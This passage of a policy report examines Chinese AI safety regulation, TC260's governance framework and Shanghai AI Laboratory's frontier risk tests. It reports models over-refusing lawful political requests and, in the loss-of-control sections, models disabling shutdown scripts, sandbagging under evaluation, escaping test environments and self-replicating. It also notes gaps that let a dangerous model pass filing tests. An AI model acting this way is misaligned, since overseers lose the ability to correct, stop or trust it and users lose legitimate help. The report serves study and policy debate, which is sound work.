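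The department's structure looks like what ByteDance promised, with a named leader, a specialist team and enough seniority to be heard, but its reported work does not. TechNode lists finding data, generating synthetic data, cleaning it, setting standards and evaluating quality, all for ByteDance's foundation models. The department grew out of a global data team that ByteDance set up in 2023, more than a year before the AIIA commitments existed. Cheng's *After Seed and Flow, ByteDance builds a new AI unit around data* also describes it as an expansion of the company's data operations for training models.

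Some of the confusion comes from translation. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and where TechNode writes "safety", Cheng writes "security". A department for data and *anquan* may mostly protect training data from leaks and tampering. That work would count towards the AIIA's data commitment, but it is not the risk assessment a safety team is supposed to do.

The new department is therefore poor evidence that ByteDance is keeping its promise on safety teams. It isn't evidence of a breach either, because the AIIA text allows any structure and the company may have people assessing risks inside Seed or elsewhere. Better evidence would be a description of who at ByteDance tests new models for dangerous abilities and whether that person can stop a release. The duties TechNode lists include neither testing for dangerous abilities nor stopping releases.

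## China's binding content rules for AI models

The word *anquan*, used throughout Chinese AI regulation, means both safety and security. The drafters of China's main technical standard for generative AI call its contents "security requirements" in English. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, prefers "safety" because most of the text is about preventing accidents rather than sabotage. The first group of risks on the standard's list is mostly political, which neither English word suggests.

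Content security is the requirement that a model's output be lawful and politically acceptable. When a Chinese company describes its safety team or safety tests, it may mean little more than content security, and the only way to tell is to look at the questions it asks its models.

Foreign readers can easily miss the difference between the safety tests Chinese developers choose and those regulators impose. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory published an English-language paper that tested Chinese and Western models for the same hazards and left out political content. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concluded that China cares about the same AI safety risks as the West. Colville, in *_China_Chatbot_26*, a newsletter on Chinese AI, objects that a large part of the tests regulators impose is based on the Party's own definition of safety. Both have a point, since Clark was responding to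 hazards the laboratory chose and Colville is describing tests required of companies that launch chatbots.

### From a trained model to a public chatbot

The binding text is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023. The Measures require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image (Pan and Xu, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, 2026). A company whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration before launch. Violations carry penalties under existing laws such as the Cybersecurity Law.

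The first draft was stricter and would have required developers to ensure that all their training data and outputs were true and accurate, which no developer could do. According to Singer and Sheehan's *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025), Chinese scholars publicly proposed changes, Baidu lobbied quietly, and the final version adopted many of their suggestions.

Under what lawyers call "dual filing", a developer has to file its algorithm with the central regulator and its generative AI service with the regulator's office in its province, as Yin, Deng and colleagues describe in *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* estimates that the process usually takes two to five months.

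The tests behind the second filing come from *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025. TC260 prepared it with help from companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, MiniMax and 01.AI. MiniMax and 01.AI are two of the three Chinese Seoul signatories, but neither has published a framework. The standard is formally a recommendation, but its stated purpose is to support filing, and under its 2024 predecessor, companies were to submit an assessment report when they filed.

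| What the developer checks | How | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Random samples before and after collection | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data after filtering | At least 4,000 items of each type by hand, and 10% of the data by software | 96% clean by hand, 98% by software |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions drawn from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% of answers free of every listed risk |
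| Questions the model must refuse | 300 drawn from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model must answer | 300 drawn from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "socialist core values". It begins with incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system, followed by harm to national security, interests and image, and then separatism. Terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, pornography and false information come later in the group. The other four groups cover discrimination, commercial violations such as leaking trade secrets, violations of personal rights such as privacy, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine.

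The first group also gets the most testing. Each of its eight risks needs at least 50 test questions and 200 blocked keywords. The full keyword list has at least 10,000 entries, and the developer updates it every week. Risks in the last three groups need only 20 questions each and no keywords.

The must-answer bank has to include questions about China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", so a developer can't pass by training its model to refuse all political questions. The model has to answer these questions without producing content that falls under the first group of risks.

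Officials also test new models themselves. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, cited by Colville, says regulators repeatedly ask a new model about the most sensitive political topics of the day. After launch, the developer must employ monitoring staff, suspend users who keep entering prohibited material, and repeat its own assessment after important updates. The repeat assessments matter because new versions of a model appear faster than filings do.

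The Cyberspace Administration of China had accepted filings for 1,245 generative AI services by 31 October 2026, according to its latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications that call a model someone else has already filed had completed a lighter registration. Each application must display the name and filing number of the model it uses.

### How a dangerous model could pass

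In a developer's bank of 2,000 test questions, minimum quotas account for 1,130, and the developer can divide the other 870 as it likes. None of the 31 risks mentions pathogens, weapons or hacking, so the developer may never write a question on these subjects. In that case, the test would not reveal that a model will explain to anyone who asks how to grow a dangerous bacterium or adapt a piece of malware.

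A more careful developer might include some questions about pathogens or malware. If 40 of the 1,000 questions drawn were on these topics and the model answered all 40 in full, it would still score 96 per cent, well above the pass mark of 90, provided its other 960 answers were acceptable. Similarly, if 10 of the 300 questions in the refusal test asked for help with weapons, the model could answer all 10, refuse the other 290 and still pass with almost 97 per cent.

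This tolerance makes sense for political content because, as Singer and Sheehan point out, a chatbot speaks to one user at a time, so a stray remark about Tiananmen threatens the Party far less than a viral post. The same reasoning doesn't apply to questions about pathogens, where one good answer to the wrong person could be enough to cause serious harm.

An official who noticed a model helping someone make a biological weapon would have grounds to object, because the standard's 31 risks include promoting terrorism, endangering someone's health and any other content that the law prohibits. But a laboratory protocol with no extremist message does not fit these categories well. Under the standard, models should also refuse only questions that are obviously extreme or obviously designed to produce illegal content. They should therefore answer many questions useful to a weapon-maker, because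 those questions look like ordinary microbiology.

In its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), TC260 told providers to pay attention to the risk that people would use AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. It also urged caution about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. TC260 attached no test questions or pass mark to this advice, and the current standard, which replaced the 2024 document in 2025, omits it. TC260 may have decided that such risks belonged in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which does not determine whether a company can launch.

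The rest of the 2025 standard is mostly ordinary security work. Developers must check their models for hidden backdoors, watch for malicious inputs, and add protection where a service runs critical infrastructure. These measures protect the model and its users from attackers, but do little to stop a user from getting the model's help to attack someone else.

### What Chinese models refuse

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, examined which political requests Chinese models refuse. They wrote requests in the voice of a citizen who wants help with lawful, peaceful political activity on 18 topics. For each topic, they varied whether the citizen wanted to organise other people or only to express an opinion, and whether the activity supported or opposed the government. They set each request in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, changing only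 the city names and the word for the government. They sent the resulting 216 requests, in English, to ByteDance's Doubao, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and four American models.

The Chinese models refused 86 per cent of the requests set in China, 24 per cent of those set abroad and 29 per cent of those set in invented places. Kimi, for example, offered a practical plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it withheld the plan and pointed the user to official channels. The American models refused 23 per cent of the requests set in China and almost none of the others.

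Chinese models refused 60 per cent of requests to mobilise people, compared with 33 per cent of requests that only expressed a view. Even when the activity supported the government, the refusal rate rose from 24 to 54 per cent if the user wanted to organise others. Earlier research similarly found that censors of Chinese social media tolerated a good deal of criticism but removed posts that could bring people together.

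These refusals go further than the written standard, since a peaceful petition in support of the government is neither extreme nor an obvious trap. The models also seem able to distinguish criticism from mobilisation. When Liu and colleagues asked them in Chinese to classify the same requests, the three that never refused the task correctly labelled criticism as non-mobilising 95 per cent of the time. Yet the four Chinese models refused 42 per cent of critical requests that involved no organising. One explanation is that developers make their models refuse too much because regulators punish a forbidden answer more than an unnecessary refusal. The experiment cannot separate this effect from those of training data or general safety training, so it doesn't show that regulation caused the pattern.

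The models avoided the request without refusing it in 23 per cent of political answers in Chinese, compared with 2 per cent in English. They gave vague or heavily qualified replies, or sent the user to official channels. Counting only refusals would therefore make the models look more open in Chinese than they are.

Pan and Xu also measured how often models gave false answers. They asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. With Chinese-language prompts, DeepSeek refused about 36 per cent and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent, while no model from outside China refused more than 3 per cent. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the foreign models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

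Three of the four Chinese models in that study date from 2023, so the rates may not describe current products. Zhipu's ChatGLM had the lowest refusal rate among them, 10 per cent, in a version released before the Interim Measures took effect. The Measures may therefore have raised refusal rates, but Zhipu's university origins might explain ChatGLM's low rate equally well.

### The companion rules of 2026

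Besides political content, China regulates chatbots' emotional interaction with users. In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and four other agencies issued rules on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July. They cover services offering "continuous emotional interaction", such as AI companions, and exempt tutoring bots and productivity tools. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), providers may not offer virtual partners or family members to minors, and must get a parent's consent for users under 14. If a user seems to be in danger, for instance from suicidal thoughts, the provider must intervene and notify a guardian or emergency contact. The December 2025 draft would have required a human to take over the conversation, but regulators softened this requirement.

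Companies changed their products in response to the rules before the rules came into force. In early July, Alibaba and ByteDance told users of their Qwen and Doubao apps that the features for creating and chatting with custom AI characters would shut down on 15 July, as Caixin reported in *Alibaba, ByteDance Pull Persona Chatbots as China Tightens AI Rules* (2026). Chinese apps call these companions and personas "agents", but they are different from the agents in the AIIA's 2026 pledge. Tencent had withdrawn a similar feature in June, and users protested that they were losing their chat histories, according to The Next Web (2026).

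The rules did not ban AI companions for adults, so the companies withdrew more than they had to. Yicai's *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* attributes the withdrawals to uncertainty about the new rules, and Trivium China's *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline* (2026) reports that Alibaba's features would stay offline until it worked out how to comply. The market has since begun to reopen through the filing system, with one human-like interaction service among the 133 new filings on the regulator's list for September and October.

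Two of China's largest technology companies gave up popular features within about three months of a final regulation, a much stronger response than any voluntary pledge has produced.

### Does the regime help with severe risks?

China's content rules may make it easier to regulate other AI risks, because the country already has a checkpoint before public release, a register of services and officials who have spent years examining companies' products. Singer and Sheehan argue that regulators learned from earlier rules on algorithms what information was useful and which interventions were technically feasible, and later adapted the registration system from those rules for generative AI. The required question bank is also a form of red-teaming, so hundreds of companies have learned to write hostile questions, score the answers and retrain a model that does badly. Adding a category for biological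 weapons would require a new entry in an appendix. With the rules on AI companions, regulators went from a draft on a new kind of harm to changed products in about seven months.

The skills used in content review transfer to safety testing less well than the institutions do. A content reviewer only has to recognise a forbidden answer, whereas a tester of biological risk has to judge whether an answer would help a novice, which takes specialists and often uplift trials. Registration also misses some dangers. According to ChinaTalk, the register leaves out companies' internal use of AI, non-public research and operations overseas. A laboratory could therefore run a hard-to-control model on its own systems for months without filing anything.

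The opposing view is that content rules take effort away from severe risks. The China Media Project, where Colville works, argues that Beijing puts political control and national development ahead of safety. It reports that closely regulated Chinese models gave its researchers instructions for weapons and drugs after a simple trick. The content rules did not prevent this misuse, but there is no evidence here that they caused the weakness. Nobody has published figures on how Chinese companies divide their safety staff between political content and other risks.

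The content rules probably still divert some resources from other safety work. Companies must pay for weekly keyword updates, monthly revisions of the question banks and teams of monitors. They can lose their right to operate if they neglect this work, but they risk little if they never test their models for pathogen-related dangers. Zhipu's focus on product safety fits these incentives. But DeepSeek published its risk policy under the same rules, so the burden of content security does not explain why other Chinese companies have not published one.

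## China's national AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260's voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework covers the dangers that China's binding content rules leave out, such as AI-driven cyberattacks and AI that escapes human control. TC260 has published it three times, always during the country's cybersecurity week in September. It addresses subjects from biased training data to robots that injure people, and it recommends measures to officials, developers and users.

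### Three versions in three years

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) was meant to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's proposal for international cooperation on AI. Concordia AI noted at the time in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, that the framework already included frontier risks.

Version 2.0 followed in September 2025. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reports that it kept the first version's structure but classified risks more finely and added principles for grading them by seriousness. Jiang's *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (2025) describes the change as a move from a static list of risks to a method for governing AI throughout its life cycle. The update also gave more weight to AI's wider social effects, such as job losses, and added principles for trustworthy AI. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the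 China University of Political Science and Law, described these changes in a state television interview reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026).

Wen considers the attention to agents the main novelty of version 3.0, released on 14 September 2026. Since late 2025, models have gone from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and agents' online actions can now have effects in the physical world. TC260 therefore gave agents and robots their own entries in the list of risks.

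The Cyberspace Administration's data and technology centre helped draft the framework, along with the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, other research institutes and companies, as 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports. It is therefore good evidence of how the regulator thinks about AI risk, but weaker evidence of what developers think.

On the day of the release, China's foreign ministry sharply criticized an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that warned of grave AI risks and described a race between democratic and authoritarian states. Lim (2026) argues in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* that Beijing wants an equal part in setting standards. TC260's framework reflects some of this rivalry. Its list of risks to the AI supply chain includes "individual countries" that use export controls to cut others off from chips and software.

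### What version 3.0 contains

In the preface, TC260 writes that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, in which models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the technology's speed and direction will outrun people's ability to foresee and control it. Three days later, Tang Jie of Zhipu described his company's small working example of this kind of self-improvement.

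TC260 calls promoting AI innovation the first priority and favours regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try new products and make mistakes under controlled conditions. It also wants timely action against risks to human survival, and research towards shared guidelines on catastrophic AI risks. The last of its five principles is to keep AI under human control at all times through laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response.

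The framework sorts risks into three classes.

| Class | Where the danger comes from | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Flaws in models, algorithms, data and computing facilities | Invented facts, poisoned training data, models that deceive their testers |
| Application | Failure or misuse of AI in practice | Agents that exceed their permissions, robots that injure people, cyberattacks by unskilled attackers |
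| Derivative | AI's effects on society, the environment and ethics | Disruption of social structures, AI that escapes human control |

The framework matches each class of risk with technical countermeasures. It then sets out measures for institutions, such as better testing capacity and the sandboxes, and guidelines for model developers, application developers, application operators and users. A company can look up a risk, find the technical response and then turn to the guidelines for its role.

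In the Chinese text, the framework's guidelines for developing models and algorithms take up about two pages, and those for building, running and using applications about seven. This emphasis makes sense for a framework that addresses the whole economy, since far more Chinese companies use models than train them. But it gives little space to the decisions that matter most for severe risks, such as whether to train a more capable model or release its weights.

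An appendix sets out how to grade risks by the setting in which people use the AI, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use. The drafters want higher-graded risks to get stronger responses. A chatbot that recommends films to a million people and a system that controls part of a power grid might run on the same model, but the second would call for stricter measures because of its setting.

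A capability threshold, by contrast, depends on what a model can do, whoever uses it. Only one of TC260's three dimensions, the level of intelligence, comes close to measuring this. A very capable model that a laboratory uses only on its own systems would have few users and perhaps no sensitive setting, so it could receive a lower grade than its abilities warrant. Whether this happens in practice depends on how much weight assessors give to intelligence alone. A self-improving AI system would probably first become dangerous during this kind of internal use.

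The appendix on managing agents is three times as long, at about nine pages. It builds on four weaknesses in the main list of risks:

- An agent may have more permissions than it needs, or an attacker may steal its credentials.
- It may misunderstand its instructions, or an attacker may replace its goal.
- The tools it calls may be malicious, or may return false data.
- Its memory may retain sensitive information or absorb planted falsehoods.

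Most of these are familiar security problems in a new setting. For instance, an assistant that can read a company's email and make payments might follow a hidden instruction in a message and transfer money to the sender. Limiting its permissions would help even if the model remained easy to fool. These problems are easier to address than loss of control because companies already know how to restrict accounts and log their activity.

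### How guidance reaches developers

Version 3.0 of the framework is guidance from a standards committee, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reports that the Chinese government issued it, which makes it sound like a regulation. The law firm Haynes Boone also described the first version as non-binding guidance in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*. Wen agrees that version 3.0 is not mandatory but says regulators can use it to judge companies, so companies have good reason to meet it beforehand. Wen also expects users to trust companies more if they do.

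The Carnegie Endowment (2025) treats version 2.0 as a possible preview of later standards and rules. This view has some support, since TC260 published a plan in January 2025, four months after the first version, for standards that would implement the framework. But the first national standards on AI security, which appeared that year, focused on current harms and left out emerging frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. The 2025 filing standard, which companies must satisfy in practice, dropped its predecessor's advice on such risks, including loss of control, while TC260 was writing more about loss of control in its guidance.

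In March 2026 the committee set up a working group on AI safety, WG9, which may narrow this gap. A group on emerging technologies previously covered AI safety along with subjects such as quantum computing. At WG9's first meeting, its chair, Zhou Bowen, called for work on frontier risks before they arise and for countries to recognise each other's test results. But three of his four vice-chairs come from the national cyber emergency team, a police research institute and a state centre that evaluates information security, so the group's membership leans towards conventional cybersecurity.

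TC260's priorities for 2026, published two weeks after the group was formed, show the same leaning. According to Concordia AI, they are:

- classifying and grading the security of AI applications
- assessing how mature an organisation's AI security is
- services that imitate human interaction
- agent safety
- guardrails, the filters and controls around a model
- data security and personal information

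The first of these could turn the framework's grading appendix into a procedure that companies must document. Work on agents and guardrails is also relevant to loss of control, but no item covers testing models for dangerous abilities. In April 2026, five months before version 3.0, the standards plan was still the one written for version 1.0.

TC260 can move faster when a product is already causing problems, as when it drafted a practical guide to safely installing, configuring, using and removing the agent OpenClaw. Its earlier emergency guidelines, from September 2025, tell organisations how to classify, grade and respond to AI security incidents, but Concordia AI noted in *AI Safety in China* that they do not explicitly address frontier risks. Both documents help people who are already running a system but offer little to a developer deciding whether to release one.

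Another route is through the industry ministry and CAICT. In February 2026 CAICT released AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, a set of tests that includes a frontier safety category for the first time. The category covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. The new version also adds tests for agents and for industries such as energy and finance.

The first version gives reason for caution. It also listed alarming topics, including a model's "appeal for power", but ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, examined results for early 2025 that covered only hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact). All fifteen models that CAICT tested hallucinated more than 10 per cent of the time. Other results that year covered the security of coding models.

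CAICT's first results for 2026 covered agents that run on users' own devices. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The tests that CAICT announced for the first half of the year included only part of the new benchmark, and Concordia AI could not tell when results from the frontier tests would be published. CAICT also anonymises its results, so outsiders could not identify which developer had a problem even if they had the full set.

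Legislation could give all of this more force. Judging by its plans in 2025, the government was in no hurry to pass a general AI law and preferred to add AI provisions to existing laws. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that mentions AI created no new binding duties for developers. Opinion in Beijing was still unsettled in May 2026, when Matt Sheehan discussed the subject in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, although AI safety had become a higher priority. In November 2026, China announced plans for national legislation covering AI throughout its life cycle.

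Proposals from legal scholars suggest what such a law might require. In early 2026, a group led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences outlined changes to its model AI law, an unofficial draft that it updates often. The changes would require developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build on, to monitor and assess extreme risks and take technical measures against catastrophes arising from loss of control or cascading failures. The same duties would extend to agents. Scholars at Wen's university separately called for a legal framework with frontier safety standards and accountability for extreme risks. Neither group writes the law, but their agreement makes it more likely that a law would cover extreme risks.

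### Following loss of control through the framework

The framework describes loss of control most concretely under inherent risks, where it covers models that behave in ways their developers did not expect. TC260 warns that, to complete a task, a model may acquire system permissions or outside resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive evaluators, hide its abilities or refuse instructions.

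A box in the text cites industry reports of this happening. Some models altered or disabled the shutdown script to keep working after an order to stop. Others recognised that they were being evaluated and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Some broke out of their test environments to get better scores and intruded into real outside systems. TC260 does not name the models or their developers. It concludes that such behaviour makes AI harder to control, interrupt and evaluate reliably.

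The framework's broad response is its fifth principle, which combines law, monitoring, warning and emergency action. According to a state media summary, 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), the framework gives companies the main responsibility for building safety into every stage of a product, from design to retirement. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, one of the drafting bodies, told the same outlet that companies should assess themselves, third parties should verify the results and regulators should make spot checks. Tests should also change as the technology does.

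Suppose a developer orders a new agent to stop in each of 100 trials, and the agent disables the shutdown script in three of them. Anyone who had read the box would recognise the problem. The developer would then grade the risk, choose matching measures, such as moving the shutdown control to a machine the agent cannot reach, and test again. An inspector could check much of this by reading the records, rerunning the trials and testing the new control.

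The inspector would find it harder to decide whether the developer had done enough, because TC260's description of the risk contains nothing like the pass marks in the filing standard. It does not specify whether three failures in 100, or even one, would be tolerable. The grade depends on judgements about the agent's intelligence and likely use, which the developer makes first.

A second difficulty would remain even with better rules. A model that can tell it is being tested may shut down when an inspector tells it to but not when a customer does. The AI Safety Governance Framework warns that such behaviour undermines evaluations. Passing a shutdown test is therefore weaker evidence of how a model will behave in use than passing a test of political content, where the model has less incentive to behave differently under test.

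Even the ordinary checks are incomplete. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the regulator's data and technology centre, told 央广网 that China still needs routine professional testing for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of guardrails. All three are easier to test than deception. Li's three layers are therefore better understood as a plan than as a description of how Chinese models are tested before release.

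At present, a regulator with access to a company's systems could check whether the company follows parts of the guidance on loss of control. The public could check almost none of this because companies don't have to publish their results. CAICT already has a test category for the risk, and WG9 could write a standard with a pass mark. Either would affect a release only if the Cyberspace Administration made it a condition of filing, as it did with political content.

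## The risk framework of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, fourteen months before version 3.0 of TC260's guidance came out. The framework sets thresholds for loss of control, which TC260's guidance does not. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, now chairs TC260's working group on AI safety, so he could try to bring the framework into national standards.

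Concordia AI calls the framework it wrote with Shanghai AI Laboratory China's first comprehensive framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose models. Until DeepSeek published its risk policy in December 2026, no Chinese document was closer in form to an American frontier safety framework. It names severe risks, sets thresholds for each and describes what a developer should do when a model crosses one. It is a guideline for developers in general, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote rules for their own models.

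### The 45-degree law

At the 2024 conference, Zhou presented what he called the 45-degree law, under which AI safety should improve at the same pace as capability. On a chart with capability on one axis and safety on the other, balanced progress would follow the 45-degree diagonal.

*Towards AI-45° Law* (December 2024) describes how to notice when AI safety and capability stop advancing in step. Red lines mark extreme risks, and yellow lines give early warning that a system's abilities are approaching them. A model below the yellow lines needs only basic testing, while one above them needs more rigorous assurance. The paper openly draws on American practice, presenting the yellow line as a complement to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

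At the 2025 conference, a director at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, cited the 45-degree law as a leading Chinese example of thinking about frontier safety. The director's praise was for the principle and did not require developers to do anything.

### Three questions and three zones

For each risk, the framework asks a developer to consider three things together. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a later companion for open-weight models, define them:

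- The deployment environment is where and how people use the model, including the regulations, the kinds of user and the oversight available.
- The threat source is whoever or whatever could set off the harm, such as a malicious user, a misaligned model or a human error.
- The enabling capability is the set of abilities that make the harm possible when the model runs without extra safeguards. The ones that matter most are bottlenecks, whose absence would prevent the harm.

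A model can therefore become more dangerous without becoming more capable, for instance when a company connects it to a hospital's systems. Considering where a model is used makes the analysis more realistic than a test of ability alone, but harder to complete in advance, because a developer can't foresee every environment.

In this framework, a red line is an unacceptable outcome. A yellow line is a threat scenario that combines a specific environment, threat source and capability and could contribute to such an outcome. The lines divide models into three zones.

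| Zone | Where the model stands | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | It has crossed no yellow line | Deploy as usual and keep monitoring |
| Yellow | It has crossed a yellow line but no red one | Strengthen safeguards and control deployment, for example by checking who customers are, restricting inputs and outputs, and overseeing where people use the model |
| Red | It has crossed a red line | Suspend development, deployment or both until safeguards have reduced the risk enough |

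The examples in the yellow row come from version 2.0 of the framework, which the two organisations published in July 2026. The red row goes well beyond the AIIA commitments, under which a company never has to stop. Like the Seoul text, the red row covers development as well as deployment, but a developer could comply with the red row by suspending only deployment.

### Cyber offence, from scenario to verdict

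Suppose a developer wants to rule out a cyberattack that shuts down a region's hospitals. In one plausible scenario, the threat source is a criminal gang without expert hackers. The environment consists of hospitals that run outdated software and a model that anyone can use with few identity checks. The enabling capability is finding a weakness in a network and writing working code to exploit it.

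The laboratory tests whether the model could help the gang with individual steps, which researchers call uplift, and whether it could carry out the whole attack itself. It measures uplift with capture-the-flag challenges from CyBench, a public benchmark. In these challenges, an AI agent in an isolated environment has to break into a server and find a hidden piece of text.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the laboratory's second testing report, found that models with better general reasoning did better on the tests. They solved easy and medium tasks quickly but consistently failed at challenges that required long planning or complex reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). When their first attempt went wrong, they typically failed to find the mistake or change strategy.

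The testers measure autonomy by asking an agent to go from analysing a weakness to a working exploit without help. In the first testing report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that none of their 18 models crossed the yellow line for cyber offence, so all were in the green zone for this risk. This result fits the scenario of a gang attacking a hospital network, because such an attack needs many steps to work in sequence. A gang whose model cannot plan that far or recover from a failed step would still need an expert.

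Researchers at the laboratory and two other Chinese institutions then built PACEbench, a more realistic test with several machines, uncertain targets and working defences. According to Concordia AI, seven frontier models succeeded in some attacks on a single weakness but did much worse against several machines. None got past a real defence such as a web application firewall, which filters malicious traffic to a website.

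These assessments go out of date quickly. Concordia AI reported in August 2026 that risk indices on its own risk monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

### What the tests of July 2025 found

The 18 models came from seven developers, and 13 of them were open-weight. Eight were Chinese, all from DeepSeek or Alibaba, so the first report didn't cover any of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments. Chen and colleagues tested Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, although Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already offered the more capable Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. Their finding that no model had crossed a red line therefore didn't cover the models most likely to do so.

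The table sets their results beside the tests that the laboratory added in February 2026.

| Risk area | What the testers looked for in July 2025 | Result in July 2025 | Added in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Solving hacking challenges, carrying out an attack alone | All models below the yellow line | A larger PACEbench |
| Biological and chemical risks | Finding errors in laboratory protocols, hazardous knowledge, refusals | Could not rule out the yellow zone for most models | Nothing |
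| Persuasion and manipulation | Shifting the opinions of people or other models in dialogue | Most models in the yellow zone | Tests of newer models on each other |
| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure, hiding abilities during tests | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Dishonesty learned from flawed training data |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Appearing to share the developer's goal while pursuing another | All models below the yellow line | Agents that pick up unsafe habits |
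| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Copying under threat of termination |
| Collusion | Several agents cooperating in fraud | No zone assigned | Nothing |

The framework calls for controlled deployment of yellow-zone models, but the persuasion result shows that developers could no longer control how some of these models were deployed. If most of the 18 models were in the yellow zone, at least ten were. Only five of the 18 were proprietary, so at least five yellow-zone models were already available for anyone to download.

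For biological and chemical risks, Chen and colleagues wanted detailed threat modelling before making any firmer claim. Their tests measured what a model knows and whether it refuses to share it. The threat scenario depends on whether that knowledge helps a novice, which only an uplift trial would show. Such uncertainty is common in biological testing, and a cautious developer would treat an unresolved result as yellow. By that standard, most of the models tested needed stronger safeguards.

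The test for uncontrolled AI research looks for a model that appears to serve its developer's objective while secretly pursuing another. It tests honesty, so a model could pass it and still be able to do most of the work of building its successor. OpenAI's thresholds for self-improvement concern that ability. The laboratory's reassuring result is therefore little evidence of how close any company is to automating its own research.

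Chen and colleagues did not assign collusion a risk zone because the risk depends on how many agents interact and so cannot be determined by testing one model's abilities. They also found that safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion gradually declined in newer models. This is arguably the report's most important result, since a trend across generations matters more to a policymaker than any one model's zone.

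### The update of February 2026

Agents were in wide use by the time of the second report, and the laboratory wanted tests that reflected how people were using them. Liu and colleagues at the laboratory tested 13 models that had not been in the first round. Eight were Chinese, from Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot, MiniMax, Tencent and Zhipu, but this time the laboratory left out DeepSeek. It had now tested models from two of the three Chinese Seoul signatories.

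For cyber offence, the testers added 17 harder scenarios to PACEbench, bringing the total to 32 environments. They also tried a defensive method in which, over repeated rounds, one AI system attacks a piece of software and another repairs it. This raised the rate at which the defenders fixed weaknesses.

The persuasion tests measured how well ten newly released models could change the views of other models. Recent reasoning models were much more persuasive than earlier generations. A training method designed to counter this cut the shift in opinion by up to 62 per cent without harming general ability. The method seems to work by making the target model harder to persuade, so it would help protect AI agents from manipulative models but would not protect people.

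To study deception, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on data that included some flawed material. A share of 1 to 5 per cent was enough to make the models dishonest on unrelated subjects, and reducing the share improved honesty only slightly. Developers who train on large volumes of data from users or other models would find it hard to keep contamination that low, so this result is worrying for ordinary products as well as severe risks.

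The new tests of uncontrolled AI research cover agents that store memories and build their own tools. Such an agent can learn an unsafe shortcut from an earlier success, or reuse a malicious tool that was convenient before. Reminding the agents to behave safely gave only superficial protection. More encouragingly, agents built on OpenClaw did not seem to become less safe after interacting on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

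A scenario added to the self-replication tests checks whether an agent with limited computing resources will copy itself or take more resources to survive when repeatedly threatened with termination. TC260 warned of similar behaviour seven months later.

Two omissions weaken the update as evidence about severe risk. Liu and colleagues ran no new biological or chemical tests, although the first report was least conclusive in that area. The summary table of experiments no longer has the column that placed each one in a zone, so the summary describes new dangers and possible remedies but not which of the 13 models crossed a line. Scores in the two reports are also hard to compare because both the models and many of the tests changed.

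### Has any company adopted it?

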